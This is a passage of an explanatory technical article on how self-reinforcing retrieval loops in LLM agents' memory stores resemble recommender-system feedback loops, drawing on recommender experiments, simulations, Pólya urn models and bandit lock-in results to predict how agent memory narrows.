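# Self-reinforcing retrieval loops in agent memory and what recommender systems research predicts

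## What is a retrieval loop in an agent's memory, and how does it resemble a recommender system?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads a task, chooses an action such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result, and continues until the task ends. Many agents also keep a memory store, a collection of records outside the model that the agent writes to as it works and searches when a new task arrives. A retrieval loop arises when the records an agent retrieves influence what it retrieves later. Retrieved records affect what the agent does, which affects what it stores and sometimes how highly it rates existing records, and later searches use this changed store.

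Recommender systems, which shops and streaming services use to choose what to show each customer, contain much the same loop. They learn from customers' choices, and customers choose largely from what the system has shown them. Researchers have studied this loop for about two decades and have models, measurements and remedies for it. Whether any of this work applies to agents depends on how closely the two loops match.

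### One cycle of the memory

The agents discussed here run on a model with fixed weights, which are the numbers a network learns in training. Most deployed agents work this way because continually changing the weights takes a great deal of data and computation, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes an agent with a library of reusable skills. Anything such an agent learns on the job has to reach the model through its input. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this external memory, the only kind considered here, from internal memory, which is held in the weights and the model's temporary states. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on one codebase for a week and, without a memory, retries on Monday the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

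The running example is a similar agent that maintains a web application. Each time it finishes work on a bug, it stores a record with the bug report, the change it made and the test result. Two records concern pages that took too long to load. In record A, the agent raised the time limit. In record B, it closed database connections that older code had left open. The tests passed both times. In this example, closing connections is the better repair because it more often removes the cause, but the agent does not know this.

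*EXPEREPAIR* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a real system that works this way, a repair agent that learns from its own past fixes without any change to its weights. Some records in its memory pair a bug with a successful patch, and others hold a failed attempt, the feedback on it and the corrected version. With the memory switched off, the share of bugs the agent fixed fell from 48.3 to 42.3 percent on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from software projects. Removing the memory would therefore end the loop, but the agent would fix fewer bugs.

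Now a new report reaches the example agent: the monthly sales page times out. The agent first passes the report through an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. It already holds a vector for the bug report in every stored record. It then scores each record by cosine similarity, which *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) writes out as

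$$\cos(v_q, v_i) = \frac{v_q^\top v_i}{\lVert v_q \rVert \, \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here v_q is the vector of the new task and v_i is the vector of record i. The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator divides by their lengths, so that only their direction affects the score. Vectors with identical directions score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Say the sales-page report scores 0.96 against record A, 0.80 against record B, and 0.60 against an old record about date formats.

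The next step is top-k retrieval, in which the agent places the k highest-scoring records in the model's context (the text the model reads before it answers) and leaves out the rest. k is usually small. Mu and colleagues use three. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, ran agents that retrieve one, three or four. With k = 1, the example agent retrieves only record A, so record B has no effect on this task, even though its score of 0.80 is fairly high.

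The model then reads the bug report together with record A and proposes a change, most likely a higher time limit. The agent applies the change, runs the tests and writes the episode back to the store as a new record, which completes one cycle.

Cosine similarity is the usual scoring rule, but a loop can form under any rule that retrieves a few records and excludes the rest. According to *MemComposer* (2026), most work on agent memory improves what agents store and how they organise it, while recall still relies on embedding similarity. Mu and colleagues preferred BM25, an older formula that scores shared words and gives rare words more weight. In their tests it matched or beat embeddings, which they attributed to error messages and stack traces, where the exact wording matters. The agent in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) uses no scores. The model lists its memory files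 and opens those whose names look relevant.

Du compresses the cycle into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

The subscript t counts steps, and in the coding example each step is one bug. The input x_t is the bug report, M_t is the memory store at step t, and R is the retrieval rule, so R(M_t, x_t) is the set of records that reach the context. The agent's current goals are g_t. The policy π_θ is the language model with weights θ, and a_t is the action it produces, here the code change. In the second equation, o_t is the feedback from the environment, such as the test output, and r_t is the reward, a number that grades the result (for example, 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail). The update rule U uses all of these to produce the next store, M_{t+1}.

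The store M_t enters the first equation and so affects a_t, and a_t enters the second and so affects M_{t+1}. The weights θ carry no time index: the model is the same at every step, and any change in the agent's behaviour between two identical bug reports, beyond chance, has to come through the store or the goals. In the simplest version of U the agent only appends. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, write it as

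$$M_{k+1} = M_k \cup \{(\tau_k, e_k, y_k)\}$$

with τ_k for the k-th task, e_k for the trajectory (the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations) and y_k for the outcome. In this equation k numbers the tasks and has nothing to do with the k of top-k. Du points out that a well-designed U does more than append: it also summarises, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes. Each of these operations gives past retrievals another chance to leave a mark on the store.

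### The ranking loop and the content loop

The store can feed back into later retrieval through the scores of existing records or through the addition of new ones. These two kinds of feedback need different remedies.

For the scores, the formula in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* is a convenient starting point. It multiplies each cosine similarity by a weight w_i(t) between 0 and 1, which expresses how important record i is at time t. Conventional systems amount to the case where every weight equals 1. Other systems let the weight depend on what happened when the agent last used the record. A weight of this sort is a credit score, a stored estimate of how useful a record has been. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, give the common update rule:

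$$Q_{i,t+1} = Q_{i,t} + \alpha \, \mathbb{1}[m_i \in S_t]\,(r_t - Q_{i,t})$$

Q_{i,t} is the credit of record m_i at step t, r_t is the reward for the task, and the learning rate α sets how much one result changes the credit. S_t is the set of records the agent retrieved. The bracketed indicator equals 1 for records in S_t and 0 for all others, so a record that isn't retrieved keeps its old credit.

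In the coding example, let records A and B both start with a credit of 0.5, let α be 0.2, and let the agent rank records by credit times similarity. The agent retrieves A for the sales-page bug, the tests pass, and A's credit rises to 0.6 while B's stays at 0.5. Then another page times out. The new bug report is more similar to B (0.92) than to A (0.86), so B would have ranked first under the original credits, by 0.46 to 0.43. With the updated credits, A ranks first by 0.52 to 0.46. The agent therefore retrieves A again and learns nothing about B. If the tests pass, A's credit rises to 0.68. This is a ranking loop, in which being retrieved raises a record's score and so makes its next retrieval more likely.

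A ranking loop can also correct itself by lowering a record's rank after a failure. If the second repair had failed, A's credit would have dropped to 0.48 and its score to 0.41, and the next such bug would have gone to B. *When to Forget* (2026) reports a simulation in which retrieval favoured high-scoring records but did not collapse onto a few of them over 10,000 episodes, because records that produced failures lost rank. However, the simulated world never changed, and the result does not show what happens when a record's usefulness drifts or when a specialised record is rarely needed. The correction also depends on failures being visible. If raising the time limit makes the tests pass every time, A's credit keeps rising, regardless of how well B would have worked.

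The content loop can form without credit scores. Suppose every weight is set back to 1 and the agent retrieves A for the sales page as before. It raises the time limit, the tests pass, and it stores a new record, A2, which pairs the sales page with a raised limit. When the sales page times out again, A2 is an almost perfect match. With k = 2, the agent now reads A2 and A, two precedents for the same repair and none for the alternative. The store has changed even though A's score has not, because the agent saved an output that a retrieved record had shaped.

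This only works if the model tends to do what its retrieved records did. Xiong and colleagues found this tendency in agents for querying health records, driving a car and detecting network attacks. The more closely the current task resembled the task in a retrieved record, the more closely the agent's output resembled the output in that record. They call this the experience-following property. It lets a content loop spread correct repairs as readily as poor ones.

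The content loop is also harder to undo than the ranking loop. Resetting every credit score to 0.5 erases a ranking loop's accumulated effect, but the content loop has no such reset, and deleting record A leaves A2 in place. Wang and colleagues trace how a faulty rule returns after its removal. The rule guides a trajectory, which the agent stores and later uses to derive a new rule with the same fault.

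A system can have a content loop, a ranking loop, both or neither. The fixed-memory baseline of Xiong and colleagues has neither, since it searches an unchanging set of correct solutions by similarity to the task. Their add-all variant, which stores every execution, has only a content loop. A read-only library of fixes whose credit scores change with use would have only a ranking loop. The simulation in *When to Forget* isolates this case. *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with both loops. The system ranks records by a weighted sum of similarity and learned credit, updates the credit of the records it placed in the context, and adds a summary of each new attempt to the store.

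### The loop in a recommender system

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) divides a recommender's operation into three stages. The system collects logs of what users click, buy or watch; it trains a model on these logs to predict what each user will want; and it serves the predictions as recommendations. These recommendations influence what users do next, which the system records in its next batch of logs. The survey stresses that such data are observational, not experimental. Users respond to what the system shows them, so the logs mix people's tastes with the system's earlier decisions. A song with no clicks may be bad, or the service may never have played it to anyone. Record B, still at its starting credit, is like the song that was never played.

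*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) models the loop formally. At time t, the recommender assigns every item i a relevance score R(u, i, t) for user u and shows the k items with the highest scores. With probability η, the adoption rate, the user picks from this list, favouring high scores. Otherwise, the user chooses independently from items they already know of. After a fixed number of steps, the system retrains on the accumulated choices and the scores change. The recommender's selection step is the same operation as top-k retrieval from an agent's memory. The scoring can also be similar. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates recommenders that score an item by the dot product of a user vector and an item vector, which is cosine similarity without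 the division by length. In those simulations, the loop made users behave more alike without making them better off.

Researchers on agent memory have begun to use the vocabulary of recommender research. In *AdaRepair-Mem*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) treat retrieval in a bug-fixing agent as a policy for choosing which past experiences to expose to the agent. Exposure in recommender research means that an item is shown to a user, and the term applies directly to a record that enters an agent's context. Zhang and Sun (2026) make the whole mapping explicit in *Agent Memory as Recommendation*, where the request takes the place of the user, stored conversation turns are the items, and the context is the slate, the set of items a recommender shows together.

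| Recommender system | Agent memory | Coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Memory record | A stored bug fix, such as record A |
| User request | Task | The report that the sales page times out |
| Exposure | Retrieval into the context | The model reads record A before it proposes a change |
| Click | Credit | Record A goes from 0.5 to 0.6 when the tests pass |

Zhang and Sun applied this mapping by building a memory selector from standard recommender parts: a search for candidates that takes little compute, a trained ranker, and a step that fills the available space in rank order. On questions whose evidence is scattered across several past conversations, it beat other memory and context-selection methods by 10 to 31 percentage points of accuracy on the LongMemEval benchmark, and it made no language-model calls to choose its records. This is good evidence that choosing records for one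 request resembles choosing items for one user. It is not yet evidence about the loop, because their selector does not learn from its own use, which they name as a next step.

The last row of the table is the loosest match. A click singles out one item from a list, whereas a passing test result applies to everything the model read. Yang and colleagues show that when an agent retrieves several records at once, all of them receive the same reward, so a record that contributed nothing still gains credit. With k = 3 in the example, the old record about date formats would share the credit for the sales-page repair. More data does not remove this error, because it gives a more precise estimate of how tasks turn out when the record is present, not of how much the record helps.

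### Where the comparison breaks

In the recommender models, what the system shows does not affect which items are created. Barlacchi and colleagues use a fixed catalogue. Chaney and colleagues add ten new items in each simulation round, but they draw the items' properties from a distribution that the recommendations do not affect. An agent, by contrast, writes the records that it later retrieves. The comparison is therefore much stronger for the ranking loop than for the content loop. Recommender research covers in some depth how the gap between record A's credit and record B's can widen, but these models contain no counterpart to A2.

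A single agent also takes the place of a whole population of users. The retail data that Barlacchi and colleagues used cover 1,021 people with different habits, so one person's odd choice hardly affects the totals. In an agent's memory, the same model reads every record and responds to every task. If the model prefers to raise time limits, that preference appears in every episode and does not average out. *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes that in research on agents that learn with frozen weights, the memory serves only the agent that wrote it, so no other reader judges the records differently. Varied tasks make up for some of this, because different kinds of bugs call for different kinds of records. This is why the table treats the task, not the agent, as the equivalent of the user.

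People can also find things without the recommender, which happens with probability 1 − η in Barlacchi and colleagues' model. The agent's nearest equivalent is a repair the model works out from its own training. Zhang and colleagues' system does this by design when no stored record is similar enough to the task. When a close match does exist, experience-following suggests that independent choices become rarer. A recommender in this kind of model gathers many people's choices before it retrains, while an agent typically updates its store after each task, so a single lucky success can immediately reorder the records.

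Another difference favours the agent, which can sometimes test its results directly. A platform never observes how much a person enjoyed a film. In the model of Chaney and colleagues, the platform does not know the user's utility, and even the user knows only part of it in advance. An agent that changes code can run a test and find out that a popular record is bad, which a recommender can only infer from behaviour. But these tests are often weaker than they look. Mu and colleagues saw patches pass the test that reproduced a bug and then fail in broader contexts, so they had their agent generate additional tests to catch such cases. Raising a time limit, for example, can satisfy a test that checks only whether the page loads. In many other settings no test exists. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that have no access to correct answers, where the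 credit comes from the agent itself or from a closely related model. These agents are in the same position as a recommender, or a worse one, because a recommender's feedback at least comes from its users.

Recommenders and coding agents also serve different purposes. A music service may want variety for its own sake, and Chaney and colleagues urge platforms to assess recommenders for diversity and novelty alongside accuracy. The owner of a coding agent wants working code. If the agent retrieves fewer and fewer distinct records, it may just have learned what works. If raising the time limit were the right fix for every timeout, for example, the agent would lose nothing by never opening record B again. The narrowing does harm when the store holds a better repair that the agent has stopped trying.

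## What do studies of recommender systems show about feedback loops?

If most users of a music service play the same few songs, those songs may be better than the rest, or they may have become popular early and stayed popular because the service kept showing them. Ordinary usage data cannot separate these explanations because the data record only one history of the market. Researchers have therefore built small markets that they can run several times, simulated recommenders, and run experiments on live platforms. The results are good evidence that repeated feedback concentrates attention on fewer items, but they differ on how it affects the variety each person sees.

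### Early luck in parallel markets

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran several copies of the same music market in parallel. Their website, Music Lab, let 14,341 participants listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other participants were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Each world kept its own download counts, which all started at zero. If a song's popularity differed between worlds by more than sampling noise, the cause had to be what the early visitors happened to choose.

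The group without counts gave the researchers a measure of quality, namely a song's share of downloads when nobody could follow the crowd. For inequality they used the Gini coefficient, which much of the later research also uses:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\,\bar{x}}$$

Here x_i is the number of downloads of song i, n is the number of songs and x̄ is the mean number of downloads. If four songs have forty downloads in total, G is 0 when each has ten and 0.75 when one has all forty. The maximum approaches 1 as the number of songs grows. The same formula works for the number of times an agent retrieves each record.

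Success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. Different songs also won in different worlds, and a song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the group without counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The ranks of middling songs were the hardest to predict.

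The researchers ran the experiment in two versions. The first showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. The second showed them in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, and both the inequality and the differences between worlds grew. Sorting by downloads is about the simplest possible recommender, so the second version is close to a ranking loop. Top-k retrieval limits exposure even more, because a record ranked below k never reaches the agent, while visitors could still find the last song in the column.

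Random assignment makes this the most direct evidence that early luck can change what becomes popular. The experiment does not measure the size of the effect in other settings, and Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets because of marketing and media attention. A later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether a false lead can sustain itself. It inverted the songs' true popularity, so that unpopular songs looked like hits, and showed the false rankings to 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Urn models, in which each draw makes a similar draw more likely, describe when such a lead becomes permanent.

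### What simulations add

Unlike Music Lab, simulations can include an algorithm that learns from its own effects, and the researcher knows what each simulated user really likes. Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users. In each round, every user chose one item and ten new items arrived. The study compared six ways of ordering the items. Four were common types of recommender, which ranked items by overall popularity, by matching attributes, by the choices of a user's friends, or by patterns in everyone's past choices (matrix factorization). The other two, included for comparison, were a random order and an "ideal" order based on the users' true preferences.

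The central comparison is between training once and training repeatedly. In the single-training runs, users saw only new items for 50 rounds, the recommender learned from their choices, and it then stayed fixed for another 50 rounds. In the repeated-training runs, the start-up lasted ten rounds, and the recommender then retrained in each of the next 90 on all the choices so far, including those it had influenced. (The paper gives the length of a run as 1,000 intervals, but both schedules add up to 100.)

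Chaney and colleagues used the Jaccard index to measure how similarly two users behaved. The index is the number of items both users chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. Two users with ten items each, five of them in common, score 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so the researchers compared each score with the same users' score under the ideal order. After single training, overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then fell back to it. Under repeated training, every recommender except the random one raised overlap above the ideal. The excess grew with the number of cycles, but utility, the benefit users got from their choices, did not increase to match. Users with lower utility generally had more excess overlap, so an average over all users can hide which users are worse off.

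Computing an agent's credit scores from one batch of tasks and then freezing them would correspond to single training, while updating them after every task corresponds to repeated training.

Exposure bias, the lack of feedback on items a platform has not shown, also causes a problem with testing. Chaney and colleagues argue that a test on a platform's logs favours recommenders similar to the one that produced the logs. For example, the film website MovieLens recommends by comparing users' ratings, so methods of the same kind will probably look better than they are on its datasets, which researchers use widely. Tests of a new retrieval rule on an agent's old logs have the same problem, because the logs contain no results for records that the old rule left out.

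Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from real MovieLens data: 1,000,209 ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. In each of 20 rounds they trained a recommender and gave every user a list. A simulated user then picked from the list, with a preference for the top, and the researchers added the pick to the data. They also worked out why popularity bias, the tendency to show already popular items more often than their quality or relevance warrants, should grow in such a loop. Let the data contain |D| ratings, and let the recommended films be more popular than the films in the data by θ on average. Adding K recommended picks then raises the average popularity of the data by

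$$\frac{K\,\theta}{|D| + K}$$

Suppose that popularity is a film's number of ratings and that recommended films have 500 more ratings than the average in the data. If each user adds one pick, the average rises by about three ratings. This shift is small, but the next recommender is trained on the shifted data and adds its own shift. The derivation assumes that θ stays positive, meaning that the recommender keeps favouring popular films.

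In Mansoury and colleagues' simulation, the average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three methods, and the share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's list fell. Women made up 28 percent of the users, and their recorded tastes shifted further than men's did, towards the average of the whole population. The researchers point out that this was a change in the system's data about people, not in the people themselves. The corresponding risk for a coding agent is that, when it faces a rare kind of bug, it comes to retrieve the records that did well on common ones.

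In both simulations a user could choose each item only once, so even the most popular film eventually ran out of new viewers. Agents don't have this limit, since they can retrieve the same record for every task. Barlacchi and colleagues did allow repeat choices in a simulation of two years with monthly retraining. With the recommender that concentrated purchases most, the Gini coefficient of Amazon purchases was 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. On data from the music service Last.fm, the differences were small. Concentration rose more slowly over time and approached a plateau.

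The agreement among these simulations is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experiments would be, because they all rely on assumptions about how people choose, and Barlacchi and colleagues took parts of their choice model from the earlier work. The simulations show that this kind of loop can concentrate attention under plausible conditions. Measuring how strong the effect is on a real platform requires data from real users.

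### Variety for one person and for everyone

"Diversity" can mean the number of different items each user consumes or the number consumed across all users, and one can rise while the other falls. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with four users who at first each consume a different item. A recommender then leads all four to consume the same two items. Each user's diversity doubles from one item to two, while the number of items consumed across all users halves from four to two. Similarly, a coding agent might at first retrieve a different record for each of four kinds of bug and later retrieve the same two general records for all of them. It would then use more records for each kind of bug but half as many overall.

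Field experiments have found opposite effects on diversity. According to Holtz and colleagues, Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found that introducing a recommender left individual diversity unchanged or raised it, while aggregate diversity fell, as in the four-user example. Holtz and colleagues found the opposite in their own experiment. In the spring of 2019, 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never streamed a podcast on the service saw a shelf of ten suggestions. About half, chosen at random, saw podcasts that a neural network selected using their music history and demographic details. The rest saw the podcasts most popular among people of their age, gender and country. Personalized suggestions raised the number of podcasts streamed per user by 28.90 percent. They also narrowed the range of categories each person streamed and increased the differences between listeners.

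Holtz and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to different algorithms, settings and measures of diversity. The baselines may matter too, because the Spotify control group already received recommendations, which were the same for everyone in a demographic group. Replacing a shared list with personal ones would make people differ more from each other. Retrieving memories by similarity to the task is like giving each person their own list, while relying heavily on credit scores is like giving everyone the same one.

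This experiment shows how a set of recommendations affected real people, but it did not contain a loop, because Spotify computed the suggestions beforehand and did not update them during the two weeks. The effects faded quickly once the experiment ended. An agent might not recover this way, because its accumulated records and scores stay in the memory store.

Nguyen (2014) describes a study that followed MovieLens users through successive blocks of ten ratings and measured how similar the films in each block were in content. Over time, both the films recommended to users and the films they rated became more similar, but users who regularly took recommendations narrowed less than users who never did. Users chose whether to follow recommendations, so those who did may have been more curious to begin with. Still, the result shows that narrowing that happens while a recommender is running is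 not necessarily caused by it. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar model users who drift towards similar items even without recommendations. In their simulations, recommendations counteract this drift within each user but make users more alike.

The simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues point the same way, provided that differences between runs are kept separate from changes within a run. At the end of the Last.fm runs, users who followed recommendations more often had spread their listening more evenly. Within any single run, however, individual diversity fell from month to month at every adoption rate, including zero, so the recommender cannot be the sole cause. The simulated users draw 40 percent of the items they consider from the overall favourites and another 40 percent from their own history, which is itself a feedback loop. A language model also has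 its own tendencies, so to find out whether a memory store makes an agent narrower, researchers have to compare it with the same agent working without one.

### Recommenders built on language models

Newer recommenders use language models or borrow their methods, which brings them closer to agents. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two conventional recommenders with two generative ones. A conventional recommender scores every item separately, while a generative one describes each item by a short sequence of codes, from coarse to fine, and produces the sequence one code at a time, as a language model produces words. The paper's simulation, RecLoop, used a language model to play each of about 5,000 buyers of office products and 19,000 buyers of toys. In each of 15 cycles, every buyer chose one of five recommended products,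 and the recommenders then retrained.

Concentration generally rose under all four recommenders. For toys, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.598 to 0.907 under the conventional model SASRec, and from 0.903 to 0.916 under the generative model OneRec, whose recommendations were highly concentrated from the start. The generative models generally kept a wider spread of product categories than the conventional ones. For office products, their lists also overlapped less between buyers by the last cycle, but for toys only one of the two generative models had less overlap than the conventional models.

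However, Yang and colleagues found narrowing inside the generative models that the recommendation lists partly hid. For office products, the ten most common first codes of the model TIGER accounted for 27.0 percent of its recommendations in the first cycle and 86.6 percent in the last. The finest codes stayed far more varied, so the model was recommending many different products from a few broad regions. Similarly, records A and A2 in the coding example describe separate bugs, but both recommend a higher time limit.

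RecLoop's buyers had to choose from the list. The researchers ran each configuration only once and did not calibrate the buyers against real behaviour. The direction of the changes is therefore more informative than their size.

Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *EchoTrace*, examined systems in which a language model generates extra training data, writes profiles of users and items, or picks the recommendations itself. They ran each system for five periods and counted every recommended item as consumed. The recommendations leaned more towards popular items in the last period than in the first. In the system where the language model picks the items, they also looked at which entry in a user's history received the most attention, a measure of how strongly the model draws on each part of its input. For 86 to 92 percent of users, that entry was an item the system had recommended earlier. When they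 replaced half of the new entries with items people had actually consumed, the figure fell to 45 to 65 percent.

Park and colleagues interpret this as growing reliance on the system's own output, but it could also be that the model simply attends to recent entries. In that case, its own recommendations would rank highest nearly always when they make up all the recent history, and about half the time when they make up half of it. The effect on accuracy is more informative. On film data, the same system's recall (the share of people's actual choices that it recommended) fell by up to 6.19 percent over the five periods in the closed loop, but rose by 23.74 percent when half the new entries were real.

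*Agentic Feedback Loop Modeling Improves Recommendation and User Simulation* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop that did not worsen popularity bias. One language model recommends an item with a reason, and another plays the user and either accepts the item or explains its objection. Both keep the exchange in memory and try again, for up to four rounds. On Last.fm data, the later rounds produced a larger share of less popular artists.

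This result is compatible with the others because it comes from a different kind of loop. The loop refines a single recommendation, without retraining, so nothing builds up over months. It chooses from a fixed list of twenty candidates, which popular items cannot crowd out, and it supplies an explicit objection whenever a suggestion is poor. The nearest equivalent in the coding example is an agent that reads a failed test and tries another repair for the same bug. Cai and colleagues give a reason to expect that informative criticism can counteract popularity within a task, but their experiment has no bearing on what happens to a memory store over hundreds of tasks.

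### Predictions for agent memory

With kinds of task in the place of users, these findings yield six predictions that experiments on agents can test.

1. Chance helps decide which records dominate. If copies of one agent start with the same store and receive the same tasks in different orders, they should end up with different favourites, mostly among records of middling usefulness. Identical favourites in every copy would count against this prediction, which rests on the strongest evidence, the randomised Music Lab experiment.
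2. Retrieval becomes more concentrated as long as the agent keeps learning from its own retrievals. The Gini coefficient of retrieval counts should rise and then level off, and it should rise less in an agent that freezes its credit scores after one batch of tasks.
3. Concentration can go on rising after the success rate has stopped improving. If the two always rise together, the agent is probably just learning which records are good.
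4. Rare kinds of task lose the most, so the average success rate will understate the harm.
5. Results that owe nothing to the retrieved records weaken the loop. An agent that solves some of its tasks without consulting the store, and saves those solutions, should narrow more slowly.
6. The records an agent retrieves can remain varied while the strategies in them converge. Counting distinct records would miss this. The support comes mainly from the RecLoop simulation, and it is the least secure of the six.

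The field experiments found both increases and decreases in variety, so the studies do not support a prediction about whether an agent will retrieve more or fewer different records for any one kind of task. The outcome probably depends on how much weight the agent's retrieval rule gives to similarity and to past success.

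## When does a small early lead become permanent?

In Music Lab, early luck helped decide which songs became popular. Whether an agent's early favourites last depends largely on how the agent uses past success to choose which records to retrieve. Mathematicians have studied this question with models simple enough to solve, and an example with two memory records is enough to show the main results. Suppose raising the time limit (record A) fixes 60 percent of timeout bugs, and closing the open database connections (record B) fixes 80 percent. These rates are fixed, and the agent does not know them.

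### Retrieval in proportion to past success

The simplest model is the Pólya urn. An urn holds balls of two colours. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. In the memory version, each record has a weight, and the agent retrieves one record per task with probability equal to its share of the total weight. If the repair works, the record's weight rises by 1; otherwise it stays the same. A record with three quarters of the weight therefore gets three times as many chances to gain more as all the other records combined.

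*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses this urn to model software that allocates police patrols. The two colours stand for two neighbourhoods, and each ball is a recorded crime. An officer goes to a neighbourhood with a probability equal to its share of the records, and any crime the officer finds becomes a new record.

If both options succeed equally often, the shares settle down, but chance determines where. The long-run share x of one option is a random draw from a Beta distribution, whose density is

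$$f(x) \propto x^{a-1}(1-x)^{b-1}$$

where a and b are the starting weights of the two options. With a = b = 1, the density is flat, so every split is equally likely, and there is a one-in-five chance that one record ends up with more than 90 percent of the weight. With a = b = 10, the split usually stays much closer to even: the standard deviation falls from 29 to 11 percentage points. The success rate does not appear in the formula, because a lower rate only slows the process down. More experience does not reveal that the options are equally good, either. Once the shares have settled, the records of success simply reflect how often each option was chosen. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, notes that economists call this outcome lock-in. It does a memory no harm, however, because neither record is better than the other.

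With unequal success rates, the outcome no longer depends on luck in the long run. Let w_A and w_B be the current weights and λ_A and λ_B the success rates. The probability that the next success belongs to A is

$$\frac{w_A\lambda_A}{w_A\lambda_A + w_B\lambda_B}$$

At equal weights, A's expected share of the new weight is 0.6/1.4, or 43 percent. At every other split, too, it is smaller than A's share of the existing weight, so A's share drifts down. Ensign and colleagues show that the better option's share approaches 100 percent however small the difference in rates. If one neighbourhood has a crime rate of 10 percent and the other 11 percent, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second.

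This result is bad for policing but can be good for a coding agent. Ensign and colleagues assume that a neighbourhood's share of patrols should match its share of crime. In their simulation of the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, estimated drug use justified sending 56.7 percent of patrols to one district, but the urn moved towards sending all of them there. A coding agent, by contrast, should always use repair B if B is better for every timeout. Splitting its retrievals in proportion to the success rates would waste 43 percent of them on A.

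The learning can be extremely slow, though. According to Pemantle, the probability of choosing the worse option after n trials shrinks on the order of

$$n^{-(p-q)/p}$$

where p is the higher success rate and q the lower. For 80 and 60 percent, the exponent is −1/4, so halving A's share takes 16 times as many tasks. For 11 and 10 percent, it takes about 2,000 times as many. The worse record can also be ahead for a while. Janson (2025), in *A note on Pólya urns*, points out that an option which loses in the end may hold most of the balls after a lucky start, although there is also a positive probability that an eventual winner that starts ahead never loses the lead. A snapshot of a memory store that shows A in front is therefore compatible with a process that will eventually settle on B.

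### Always retrieving the record with the best average

Most agents retrieve the k highest-scoring records rather than sampling at random in proportion to weight. With k = 1 and scores based on past success, this is a greedy rule that always picks the record that has worked best so far. Suppose record A succeeds with probability 0.6 and record B with probability 0.8. The agent tries each once, then always retrieves the one with the higher average success. With probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, A succeeds and B fails, so A's average is 1 and B's is 0. Later failures can lower A's average but never to 0, because it includes one success. B's average can change only if the agent retrieves B, so it stays at 0 and the agent keeps using A, the worse record, permanently.

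The urn cannot get stuck like this, because B always keeps some weight and therefore some chance of retrieval. Under greedy retrieval, the agent loses 0.2 successes per task indefinitely in the unlucky 12 percent of cases, which averages to at least 24 lost repairs per 1,000 tasks across all cases. The greedy rule may still do better on average over a short period, since the urn starts by retrieving A half the time in every case. However, the urn's loss per task shrinks towards zero as tasks accumulate.

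0.12 is a lower bound, because other sequences also end with A permanently ahead. Both records fail their first trial with probability 0.08. If the agent then breaks ties at random until one of them succeeds, A succeeds first with probability 3/7 and keeps its lead permanently, which adds 0.034. A can also end up ahead after B succeeds at first, if B's average later falls below one half and A's never does. The gambler's ruin formula gives this a probability of 0.017. These additions bring the total to 0.17, and less obvious sequences add a little more.

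More trials at the start help less than one might expect. With ten trials of each record, the chance that B fails all ten is about one in ten million, but B can be abandoned without failing every time. It only has to look somewhat worse than A at the end of the trials, while A's average holds up afterwards. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models customers who arrive one at a time, see all earlier reviews and choose between two products. If everyone picks the product with the better average, they are following the greedy rule. The paper proves that when the true difference between the products is small compared with 1/√N, where N is the number of initial trials of each, the probability that nobody ever chooses the better one again is at least on the order of 1/√N. Halving this lower bound takes four times as many trials. The bound is of the same order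 if customers mark down products with few reviews.

An agent might try several records on the same bug, which would give B more chances. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies a similar case, in which each user makes several choices in a row and may experiment if this improves their own later choices. The paper proves that with two options of uncertain success and a small penalty for each attempt, any fixed number of choices per user leaves a positive probability that users give up on the better option after a few trials. Each user stops experimenting when it no longer helps with their own task, even if the information would be valuable to later users. Retries within one bug have the same limit if the agent stops as soon as the tests pass. There are exceptions to the paper's result. For example, if outcomes never vary and only the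 best result counts, the first user tries both options and everyone afterwards knows which is better.

### How strongly past success counts

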